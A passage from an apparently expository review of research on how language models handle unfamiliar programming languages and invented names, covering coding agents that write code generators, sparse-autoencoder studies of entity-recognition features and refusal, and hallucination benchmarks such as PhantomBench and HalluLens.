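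Sharma and Chopra link the two patterns to rarity. They argue that the model fails to learn the grammar of the rarest languages, while in less rare ones it learns the grammar but cannot translate the method into the available commands. Their counts do not quite fit this division, because Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories (86) than Whitespace (125).

The division may instead reflect how strict each grammar is. Brainfuck ignores every character that is not a command, so the interpreter accepts almost any text in which the brackets match. A low rate of rejected programs is therefore weak evidence of how well a model has learned Brainfuck.

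Another problem with the Whitespace result is that the paper describes the language as ignoring visible characters, but reports in its error analysis that the interpreter rejected programs at the first visible character. An interpreter that followed the description would have run some of these programs, though the spaces between the English words would probably have kept them from working correctly.

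### The same languages with files and an interpreter

A later study by an overlapping team gave the models tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six coding agents on the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

An agent worked through the problems in order, and its files stayed available from one problem to the next. The prompt contained a short reference card for the language. The agent could run programs on its own inputs any number of times. It could submit up to three programs for each problem, and the only feedback on each submission was how many of the six hidden tests it passed.

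GPT-5.4 took part in both studies at the same reasoning setting. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| Language | Tagged repositories | Documentation only | With up to five revisions | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | not tested |
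| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

It averaged 99.7 percent across the four languages. More informative feedback cannot explain the jump, because the earlier study had shown the model the expected output of the tests that determined its score.

Among the other agents, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7 and Kimi K2.5 11.3. But the same six agents had scored within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python projects. When the researchers repeated each run twice, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems.

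### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The logs show that the best agents often succeeded in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by writing a *generator*, a program in a familiar language that outputs code in the unfamiliar one. Sharma and colleagues call this *metaprogramming*, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and Opus's 1,884-character handwritten program failed. Opus then wrote a Python script that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests. It kept the script's functions in a file and reused them for later problems.

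This much smaller generator illustrates the principle:

```
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code = ""
        self.position = 0

    def go(self, cell):
        steps = cell - self.position
        self.code += ">" * steps if steps > 0 else "<" * -steps
        self.position = cell

    def read(self, cell):
        self.go(cell)
        self.code += ","

    def add(self, source, target):
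        self.go(source)
        self.code += "["
        self.go(target)
        self.code += "+"
        self.go(source)
        self.code += "-]"

    def show(self, cell):
        self.go(cell)
        self.code += "."

first, second = 0, 1
bf = BF()
bf.read(first)
bf.read(second)
bf.add(second, first)
bf.show(first)
print(bf.code)
```

It prints the eleven characters from the start of this section. They are still the wrong program for the problem, but the mistake is now easier to see and correct. The memory cells have names, and the `go` function works out every move between them, so the author no longer has to remember the current position. To handle numbers properly, Opus added functions to store a number as separate digits with a sign, do arithmetic, and print the result.

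The formula for compile rates in the previous section suggests why this helps. If each of 1,884 handwritten characters has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole program is right only about 15 percent of the time. With a generator, the agent has to get each function right only once, and it can test the functions separately.

The agents also adapted their methods to the target language. A common test for whether one string is a rotation of another uses substring search. In a separately recorded session, Opus rejected that test because substring search is hard to build in Brainfuck, and planned to compare the strings at every offset instead.

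### Forbidding the strategy and passing it on

Sharma and colleagues banned the generators to find out how much they contributed. Opus then solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98.

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these numbers. To enforce the ban, the researchers removed the agents' command line and every tool that could run a generator. Agents could have used the same tools for other purposes, such as checking many inputs at once, so some of the fall may come from losing those other uses.

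Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with at most 5 in the earlier study. Generators therefore account for only part of its improvement. The rest could come from any of the other changes, such as unlimited test runs or files that carry over between problems. The researchers did not test these changes separately with GPT-5.4, but they did limit test runs for three other agents. Opus solved more problems as the limit rose, while Haiku stayed near zero even with unlimited runs.

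Generators written in JavaScript or Rust also worked. Opus solved 64 Brainfuck problems with a Python generator, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 79, 77 and 79 respectively. GPT-5.4's generators for the sum problem had much the same structure in all three languages.

Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach the strategy to three weaker agents. One version of the prompt contained written advice, mostly drawn from Opus's work, to write a generator, build reusable functions, store numbers as digits, and fix the generator instead of its output. Another version added a small library of working code but no solutions to any of the problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

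| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Brainfuck: advice | Brainfuck: advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | Befunge-98: advice | Befunge-98: advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |

The researchers conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini had more trouble building the code to carry out an idea than coming up with the idea. The Brainfuck results support this, because the library already contained the functions for storing, calculating and printing numbers. It is harder to explain why the Befunge-98 library raised GPT-5.4 mini from 15 problems to 64, since its only program was a simulator for running Befunge-98 code and the agents already had an interpreter.

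### Whether the first study found a ceiling

Whitespace is the clearest test of the ceiling claim. In the first study, no model solved a Whitespace problem with any method. When run as agents, GPT-5.4, Opus and Sonnet solved all 80 problems, and even Haiku solved 65.

Whitespace's invisible characters seem to have been more of an obstacle than the language itself. According to an appendix of the agent study, Opus started its Whitespace session by writing an 84-line *assembler*, a program that turns named instructions such as `push` and `add` into the right spaces and tabs. The main text contradicts this by listing Whitespace among the languages in which agents could write solutions directly. The appendix is more convincing because it describes the assembler in detail and explains that ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt invisible code.

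GPT-5.4 had the same exposure to these languages in training in both studies, so unfamiliarity alone cannot have caused the limit that Sharma and Chopra reported. Their result holds for the narrower case where a model must write the finished program itself, without tools and with at most five revisions. Few-shot examples, repeated sampling and written criticism did not change those conditions, which is probably why they made little difference.

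The two studies are not a controlled comparison, and they may not have used exactly the same rules. A sample Shakespeare program in the first paper, which Sharma and Chopra say they verified, sets a variable with the line "You are 72." The reference card in the second study lists that line as invalid. Such differences could explain some failures in the first study, but they could hardly explain a rise from near-total failure to near-total success in all four languages.

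### Rare, or just difficult?

The inventors of these languages made them hard to use on purpose. A low score could therefore mean that a model was trained on too little Brainfuck, or that adding numbers in Brainfuck is hard even for someone who knows the language well.

Sharma and Chopra answer that difficulty alone does not make AI systems fail. They point to systems that solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and to others that made new mathematical discoveries. They also note that models do well in Rust, even though it is less common than Python.

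This reply addresses the difficulty of the problems, but the objection is that the solutions are hard to express with eight commands. The Python scores show that the models could solve the problems. Rust does not resolve the objection either, since it has variables, functions and whole numbers like other mainstream languages. Sharma and Chopra also mention that one of them wrote working solutions to most of the problems from the documentation alone. But that author could test each solution in an interpreter, as the agents later did, and the paper has no measurements of how people perform.

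The agents' scores give a rough way to separate the two explanations. If rarity mattered most, the agents should have done best in Brainfuck, which is by far the most common of the four languages.

| Agent | Brainfuck | Whitespace | Befunge-98 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
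| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3% | 88.8% | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 81.3% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 2.5% |

Brainfuck was the hardest language, or tied for hardest, for five of the six agents. All six did at least as well in Whitespace as in any other language. This may be because Whitespace has single instructions for reading, multiplying and printing whole numbers, while a Brainfuck program has to build these operations from steps that add or subtract 1.

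Difficulty therefore explains much of the variation between these languages when agents have tools. Rarity may still hurt performance, since GPT-5 without help solved under 5 percent of the problems in Cangjie, an ordinary but new language. Both teams mention that an experiment with an invented language could separate the two effects, but neither has run it.

### Translating from a language the model knows

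The idea of letting a model write something familiar and then translating it predates these agents. In *Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code in Very Low-Resource Programming and Formal Languages*, Mora, Wong and colleagues (2024) applied it to UCLID5, a language for which only a few hundred code examples exist. Engineers use UCLID5 to describe a system, such as a traffic light, as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and then to check by logic that the system behaves as intended.

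The researchers first asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo for UCLID5 code directly. None of the 660 answers followed the grammar, and the code resembled different programming languages at different times. They then asked for Python code that used a nonexistent library called FormalVerificationLibrary. These answers were much more consistent. Many defined the system as a class with one method that described how it moves from one state to the next, and UCLID5 programs have a part that corresponds to this method.

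The library was an unseen entity, and the models answered by borrowing from real Python libraries. Usually a programmer would treat such answers as errors. Mora and colleagues instead used them as a design: they defined a restricted form of Python that matches what the models tended to write, and built a compiler that translates it into UCLID5. They call the method SPEAC. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a program for the task in Python.
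2. Repair software removes everything that the restricted form does not allow. It then looks for contradictions between the remaining parts and removes as little as it can to resolve them, leaving gaps.
3. The software fills a gap itself if the rest of the program determines what belongs there.
4. The model fills the other gaps, and the software checks the program again, for up to five rounds.
5. The compiler translates the finished program into UCLID5.

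In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo declared a traffic light's state as a two-bit value but assigned integers to it. The software kept the assignments and changed the declaration.

Mora and colleagues tested the method on 33 textbook exercises that they had not used to design it. The table shows how many programs passed all of the UCLID5 compiler's checks.

| Method | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
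| One example in the prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 |
| Three examples and step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 3 |
| Five rounds of compiler messages | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on 317 UCLID5 programs | 2 | not tested |
| SPEAC | 28 | 24 |

A program can pass the checks and still be wrong. One author rated the 52 programs that SPEAC produced and found 33 correct or nearly so. The traffic light program passed every check but treated the arrival of a pedestrian as something the light controls. The study covers only one language and two models that are now old, so the gain may be larger or smaller for other languages and models.

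With both SPEAC and the agents' generators, the model writes Python, where its habits are correct, and an ordinary program produces the unfamiliar code by fixed rules. The main difference is that experts write this program in SPEAC, while the agents wrote their own and used an interpreter to find the mistakes.

For Velk, such a translator could take ordinary Python and add 1 to each list position, so the model could keep counting from 0. Whoever writes the translator would still have to know that Velk counts from 1. An agent with only the three-line program from the first section, and no manual or interpreter, could not find this out.

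## How does a model detect that a name is unfamiliar?

A model that has no facts about Velk can still answer acceptably by stating that it has none. This requires the model's calculations to differ between names it has facts about and names it doesn't, and the difference to affect what the model writes. Researchers have found such a difference in several models, but it does not always lead the model to decline to answer.

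### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers look for this difference in the model's representations. A single number in a representation rarely has a clear meaning, because it helps to encode many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few *features* from a large fixed set:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the representation and b is a constant. Each d is the direction of one feature, a list of numbers as long as x, and each a measures how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises every active feature, so for any given token nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "sports". The label is their interpretation, but they can test it by *steering*, or adding the feature's direction to x while the model runs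 and observing how the output changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate known names from unknown ones. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models complete several facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. Some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess a fact correctly or know only facts that the test left out. The unknown names belong to real things, so many may be rare in the training data rather than absent from it.

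For each feature, the researchers compared how often it was active at the last token of the name:

separation = share of unknown names with the feature active − share of known names with the feature active

For features that indicate a known name, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of thing, so a feature that scored 0.6 on all four would rank above one that scored 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs.

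The best features were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 in the smaller model. That model's top unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It was also active on "Turquoise Submarine" as the title of a Beatles song, while the top known-name feature was active on "Yellow Submarine". Both titles consist of ordinary words, so rare tokens alone can't explain the difference. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

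Steering showed that these features affect whether a model declines to answer. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Steering it with the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them, whatever type of thing was named, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

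The researchers steered with roughly twice the magnitude of the representation itself, so these results show what a feature can do at high strength. They also removed the unknown-name direction from the weights of Gemma 2 2B, a test that is more informative about normal use, and the model then declined to answer far less often.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant. The base model therefore already distinguished known from unknown names, and post-training apparently taught it to use this distinction when deciding whether to answer.

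The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Each layer's attention is split into several *heads*, which bring in information separately. Ferrando and colleagues found that certain heads in Gemma 2's upper layers extract attributes from the last token of a name, much as Geva and colleagues had described in older models. These heads attended more to known names. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to a name, even a known one, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. If the known-name feature mistakenly activates on an invented name, these heads will presumably extract whatever the earlier layers carried over from similar names.

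Asking a model whether it knows a name is less reliable than examining these features. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how an unfamiliar name leads to an apology in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's feed-forward networks with a more readable approximation built from 30 million features. It then maps how those features activate or suppress each other on a single prompt. Because the map describes the approximation, the researchers tested their conclusions by steering the original model.

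Their example is an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Text like this usually continues with a sport, so the model made a reasonable prediction. When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The map explains the apology as follows:

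1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which favour an apology. This seems to happen whatever the user asks.
2. The tokens of the name, together with a feature for first names, activate features for unfamiliar names. These make the "can't answer" features more active.
3. The question about sport activates features that favour naming a sport.
4. The model has no features for Michael Batkin that could suppress the "can't answer" features, so they outweigh the sport features and the answer begins with an apology.

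By contrast, features related to Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". This model therefore declines by default unless it recognises the name.

Steering supported most of this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features in the question about Jordan did not make the model decline, and most effects required making the features much more active than normal. The researchers infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation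 for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from these successes.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the model's "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the features that would have led to an apology. When the researchers suppressed these recognition features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

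When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. Its "known answer" features were inactive, and activating them made the model invent a paper. Karpathy's greater fame thus led to a worse answer, because nothing stopped the model from answering and it named a typical paper from his field.

An unseen entity with a familiar name could cause the same error. "Python 40" doesn't exist, but Python is very familiar to the model, and this might be enough to switch off refusal when a user asks how lists changed in that version. These features also wouldn't respond to `scores[1]`, because it contains no unfamiliar name.

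### Detection without declining

Gemma 2 2B can detect that a name is invented and still make up an answer about it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the model's chat version 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's representation as input, to tell the two sets apart. The probe separated them perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still invented an answer to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

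The score was perfect partly because the researchers chose names that were clearly not real, which made the test easy. They point out that the output of a single attention head also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the model represents degrees of familiarity. In a harder set of questions, the model declined to answer 40 percent of the questions about obviously invented names but only 13 percent of the questions about plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora".

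Galeone and colleagues then took a feature that is active on unrecognised names and amplified it by up to 50 times, but the model did not decline any more often. This seems to contradict the steering results of Ferrando and colleagues, who used the same model. However, Galeone's feature is in layer 22 of 26, while Ferrando's team chose theirs from the middle layers. Two of the main heads that extract attributes are in layers 18 and 20, so a change in layer 22 comes too late to affect them. This may explain the discrepancy, though neither team tested it.

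Galeone and colleagues attribute the model's failure to refuse questions about invented names to the angle between two directions in its representations. One direction separates invented names from real ones, and the other favours words that begin a refusal. The two are about 83 degrees apart, so moving along one hardly changes the position along the other. Steering with a mixture of both raised the refusal rate from 13 to 60 percent for plausible invented names and from 40 to 73 percent for obvious ones. The model mistakenly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

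The angle cannot be the whole explanation. It is almost the same in Llama 3.2 1B, which declined all the questions about invented names, and in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which declined 40 percent. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle does not predict whether steering will work. Their evidence shows that a model can distinguish invented names from real ones without acting on the difference. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between whether a question has an answer and whether the model abstains.

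A developer could avoid this problem by measuring familiarity directly and making the model decline to answer whenever familiarity is low. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studies the Polish Bielik models, warns that such a rule makes the model decline more often on real but little-known things. It also finds that steering can suppress abstention as easily as produce it.

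### Models that answer by default

The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku does not fit every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested three small models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the training data ended. None used invented names, so the questions about later events are the closest test of how the models handle unseen entities.

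Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, all about later events. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It declined none of the 153 obscure questions, although it got 102 of them wrong. Nearly every question about a later event names a year, so the model seems to react to the date rather than to an unfamiliar subject. If so, it would probably not decline a question about Velk that mentioned no recent year.

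Kazei then searched 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder at the model's last layer. One feature was active in every refusal, but also in 49 percent of the wrong answers. It makes the word "As" more likely, and steering with it alone made all 30 tested wrong answers start with a typical refusal word. Other features typical of refusals corresponded to a polite, official or apologetic tone. Kazei found no equivalent feature for wrong answers, whose most typical features reflected topic and phrasing.

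If this is correct, Qwen3-1.7B has no internal marker for an invented answer, which results from the model answering in its ordinary way when the fact is missing. However, the search covered only one set of features in one layer, and those features reproduced only half of the variation in the representations. A marker could exist in the other half or in an earlier layer.

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree. They found that a small number of features accounted for most of the difference between false and factual answers in Gemma 2 9B, and they use such features to detect errors. But these features might reflect topics on which the model often makes mistakes, rather than invention itself. The detection method also ranks features by how much they favour the wrong word over the right one, and any wrong answer will have some features that do this. The study covers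 factual errors in general and does not examine unseen names separately.

Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B along the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers, with a single push just before the first word of the answer. The table shows results for 30 questions per row, using one of the stronger pushes each way.

| Original answer | Pushed away from declining | No push | Pushed towards declining |
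|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% declined | 0% declined | 30% declined |
| Declined | 17% declined, 77% wrong | 100% declined | 100% declined |
| Correct | 93% correct | 100% correct | 57% correct |

When Kazei pushed the model towards declining, 97 percent of the originally wrong answers began with a typical refusal word, but only 30 percent ended as refusals. In the others, the model went on to give an answer anyway. Forcing the answer to start with a refusal phrase, without any steering, had about the same effect. The direction therefore controls how an answer opens more than what it goes on to claim. Pushing the model the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals had not been hiding much usable knowledge. (Kazei regards the 10 percent in the first row as a side effect of the size of the push.)

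Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to Claude. It declined 97.5 percent of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly, compared with about 37 percent for Qwen. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Llama declined 62.9 percent and Qwen only 1.7 percent. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar division in a panel of models asked about people. Some often declined, while others always wrote a confident biography.

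The likely cause is post-training. Kazei notes that Meta's developers taught Llama 3 to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and says that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable. The claim about Gemma is doubtful, because Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage from the Gemma 2 report that describes training examples that encourage refusals. Settling the matter would require giving the same base model different kinds of post-training, which Kazei proposes as future work.

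Kazei also groups Gemma 2 with Claude as a model that declines by default, but the evidence for this is weak. Gemma 2 2B invented most of its answers about Norlandia and similar names, and steering it with the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. These results better fit a model that has a signal for unknown names but often answers anyway.

### Unfamiliar statements and known facts

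Unfamiliar names can also change what a model says about things it knows. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families whether statements were true, false or neither. It then repeated the questions with 100 other statements in front. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as one that places the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used pseudowords, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

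The researchers counted how many true statements a model stopped accepting:

retraction rate = true statements accepted only without the added text / all true statements accepted without it

If a model first accepts 200 true statements about cities and later rejects 102 of them, its retraction rate is 0.51. The table gives the median rates across the models. The researchers made two sets of pseudoword statements, one with letter patterns like those of the real statements and one with patterns like those of the fictional ones.

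| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudowords, with letter patterns from real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pseudowords, with letter patterns from fiction | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Familiar fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Familiar fiction, only what is true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The invented statements disturbed the models' answers more than the fictional ones, even when their letter patterns matched. The difference was less clear for a third subject, the medical uses of drugs. Dies and colleagues could not see the training data, so they estimated how familiar each kind of statement was. The probabilities the models gave to the words supported this estimate, since the invented statements came out as the least familiar.

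A model may retract a statement without having lost the fact. An answer of "neither true nor false" also counted as a retraction, and after 100 statements about places like Norminsk, a model may treat the next question as part of the same invented world. The researchers also tested the models' representations by training a probe to treat the invented or fictional statements as true. This changed the probe's verdict on fewer than 8 percent of the true statements it had previously accepted. The models' internal distinction between true and untrue statements appears more stable than their answers, though the comparison is loose because the probe test put no extra statements in the prompt.

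The retractions often involved ambiguous, technical or little-known subjects. In 15 of the 21 models, they included rare or obscure concepts such as "ptomaine" and "nard", which the models had probably seen less often in training.

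## How often do models describe things that do not exist?

A model may detect that a name is unfamiliar and still describe the thing as if it existed. How often this happens depends on the model, the kind of name and the wording of the question. PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's collection of invented terms and names, is large enough for comparing all three.

### Recombining real names

Jung and Gonen started with 17 collections of real terms and names, including medical and legal terms, science glossaries, festivals, elections and accidents. They used a different method for terms than for names.

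To make a new technical term, their software replaces half the words in a real one. The replacements are words from other terms or blends such as *entermolecule*, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into *entermolecule chemistry*. To make a new name, the software joins a phrase that recurs in many real names to a rarer phrase from the same category. For example, it joins "Methods in", which is common in conference titles, to the rarer "Intelligent Human" to make *Methods in Intelligent Human*. The software then discards any term or name that appears in the Dolma text collection.

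Some of the invented terms and names are odd, such as *triathlon at the Shooting Championships*. Two people rated a small sample alongside rare real terms and names. The invented terms seemed about as plausible as the real ones, but the raters hardly agreed on plausibility. The invented names scored 2.64 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 3.62 for the real ones, which matters because a vague name could loosely fit something real.

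Each name appeared in questions about whether the thing exists, what it means, when it arose or happened, and where. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer was an abstention. On a sample of 120 answers, it agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other. It was also one of the models tested, so it judged some of its own answers.

The *hallucination rate* is the share of answers that the judge did not accept as abstentions. The table gives this rate for the six models that took the full test. Each rate is an average that weights the 17 collections equally, although one collection of medical terms supplied nearly half of the names.

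| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
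| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

The models invented answers about twice as often when asked what something means as when asked whether it exists. Gemma 3 raises both averages, but the ratio is similar without it.

Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when a question presupposes that the thing exists. This can't be the full explanation, because "When did it originate?" presupposes existence at least as strongly as "What does it mean?", yet models invented less in response to it. Llama 3.1 invented less when asked for a date than when asked directly whether the thing existed. Jung and Gonen also point out that a date or a place has to take a narrow form, while almost any plausible description can pass as a meaning. In a smaller test, models also invented more when asked about a term's origin, uses and related concepts than when asked about dates and places, which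 supports this explanation. The scoring probably also lowers the count for dates, since a model that treats the thing as real but gives no date still counts as abstaining.

### A train crash involving an airline

*Delta Air train crash* is one of the invented accidents. Names of real accidents often end in "train crash", and "Delta Air" presumably comes from accidents involving Delta Air Lines. Jung and Gonen asked several models where the event took place.

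Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave "North Tarrytown train disaster" as another name for it. Mistral 7B answered that the crash was not widely known, then described a Delta shuttle train colliding at Los Angeles International Airport on November 1, 2017. Qwen 3 8B answered that no such event seemed to be well documented, but added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

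Both halves of the name influenced the answers. Gemma described an ordinary rail disaster and gave it a typical title for one. The other two models placed the event at airports, where an airline and a train could plausibly meet. All three added a specific place, and two added a year, although these details vary between similar accidents.

Qwen's answer also shows that a model can express doubt about an invented event and still make specific claims about real things. To see how common this is, Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstentions. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those contained something false or nonexistent. About one in six abstentions therefore included an error that the hallucination rate does not count. The sample is too small to give a rate for any one model.

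### Larger and more specialised models

Jung and Gonen tested other models on a smaller set of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of them, had an average hallucination rate of 14 percent on terms and 32 percent on names. It accepted 29 percent of the invented names even when asked directly whether they existed. Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, averaged 7 percent on terms and 9 percent on names.

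Model size also had no consistent effect within a family. When asked where an invented event or place was, Qwen 3 made up an answer 33 percent of the time with 1.7 billion parameters, 16 percent with 14 billion, and 43 percent with 32 billion. Llama's rate rose from 4 percent with 8 billion parameters to 36 percent with 70 billion.

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. When asked whether the inventions existed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 accepted only 4 to 15 percent of them. But when asked what the inventions meant, they made up a meaning in 55 to 67 percent of cases. The study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning training, so something else about these models could explain the results.

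More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS. On questions about the places of invented terms, its rate fell from 73 percent at the low setting to 44 percent at the medium one. But the rate covers only finished answers, and at the medium setting the model finished only a quarter of its answers to these questions before reaching the length limit. It may have finished mainly the answers in which it was going to abstain. On existence questions, where it finished nearly every answer at both settings, the difference was less than 2 percentage points.

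Specialist training had mixed results. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, invented answers about nonexistent medical terms 47 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the general model. But BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral, did so 76 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for its general counterpart. SaulLM, a legal version, also did worse than its general counterpart on nonexistent legal terms, at 90 percent compared with 64 percent.

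### When a low rate reflects caution

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but be useless. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about common real things. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates in the table above also tended to decline these questions more often, so their low rates may come partly from a general tendency to decline.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on both invented and real things. They created 2,000 names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing words from existing names, as in the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked the results against the original lists. They also had language models make up businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and used a search engine to rule out existing ones. The questions about real things came from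 Wikipedia articles that the models had probably seen in training.

The first two columns below show how often a model treated the invented thing as real. The last two show how often it declined a question about a real thing and how often it answered correctly.

| Model | Invented species and medicines | Invented businesses, events and products | Real things: declined | Real things: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
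| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 52.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% | 17.3% |

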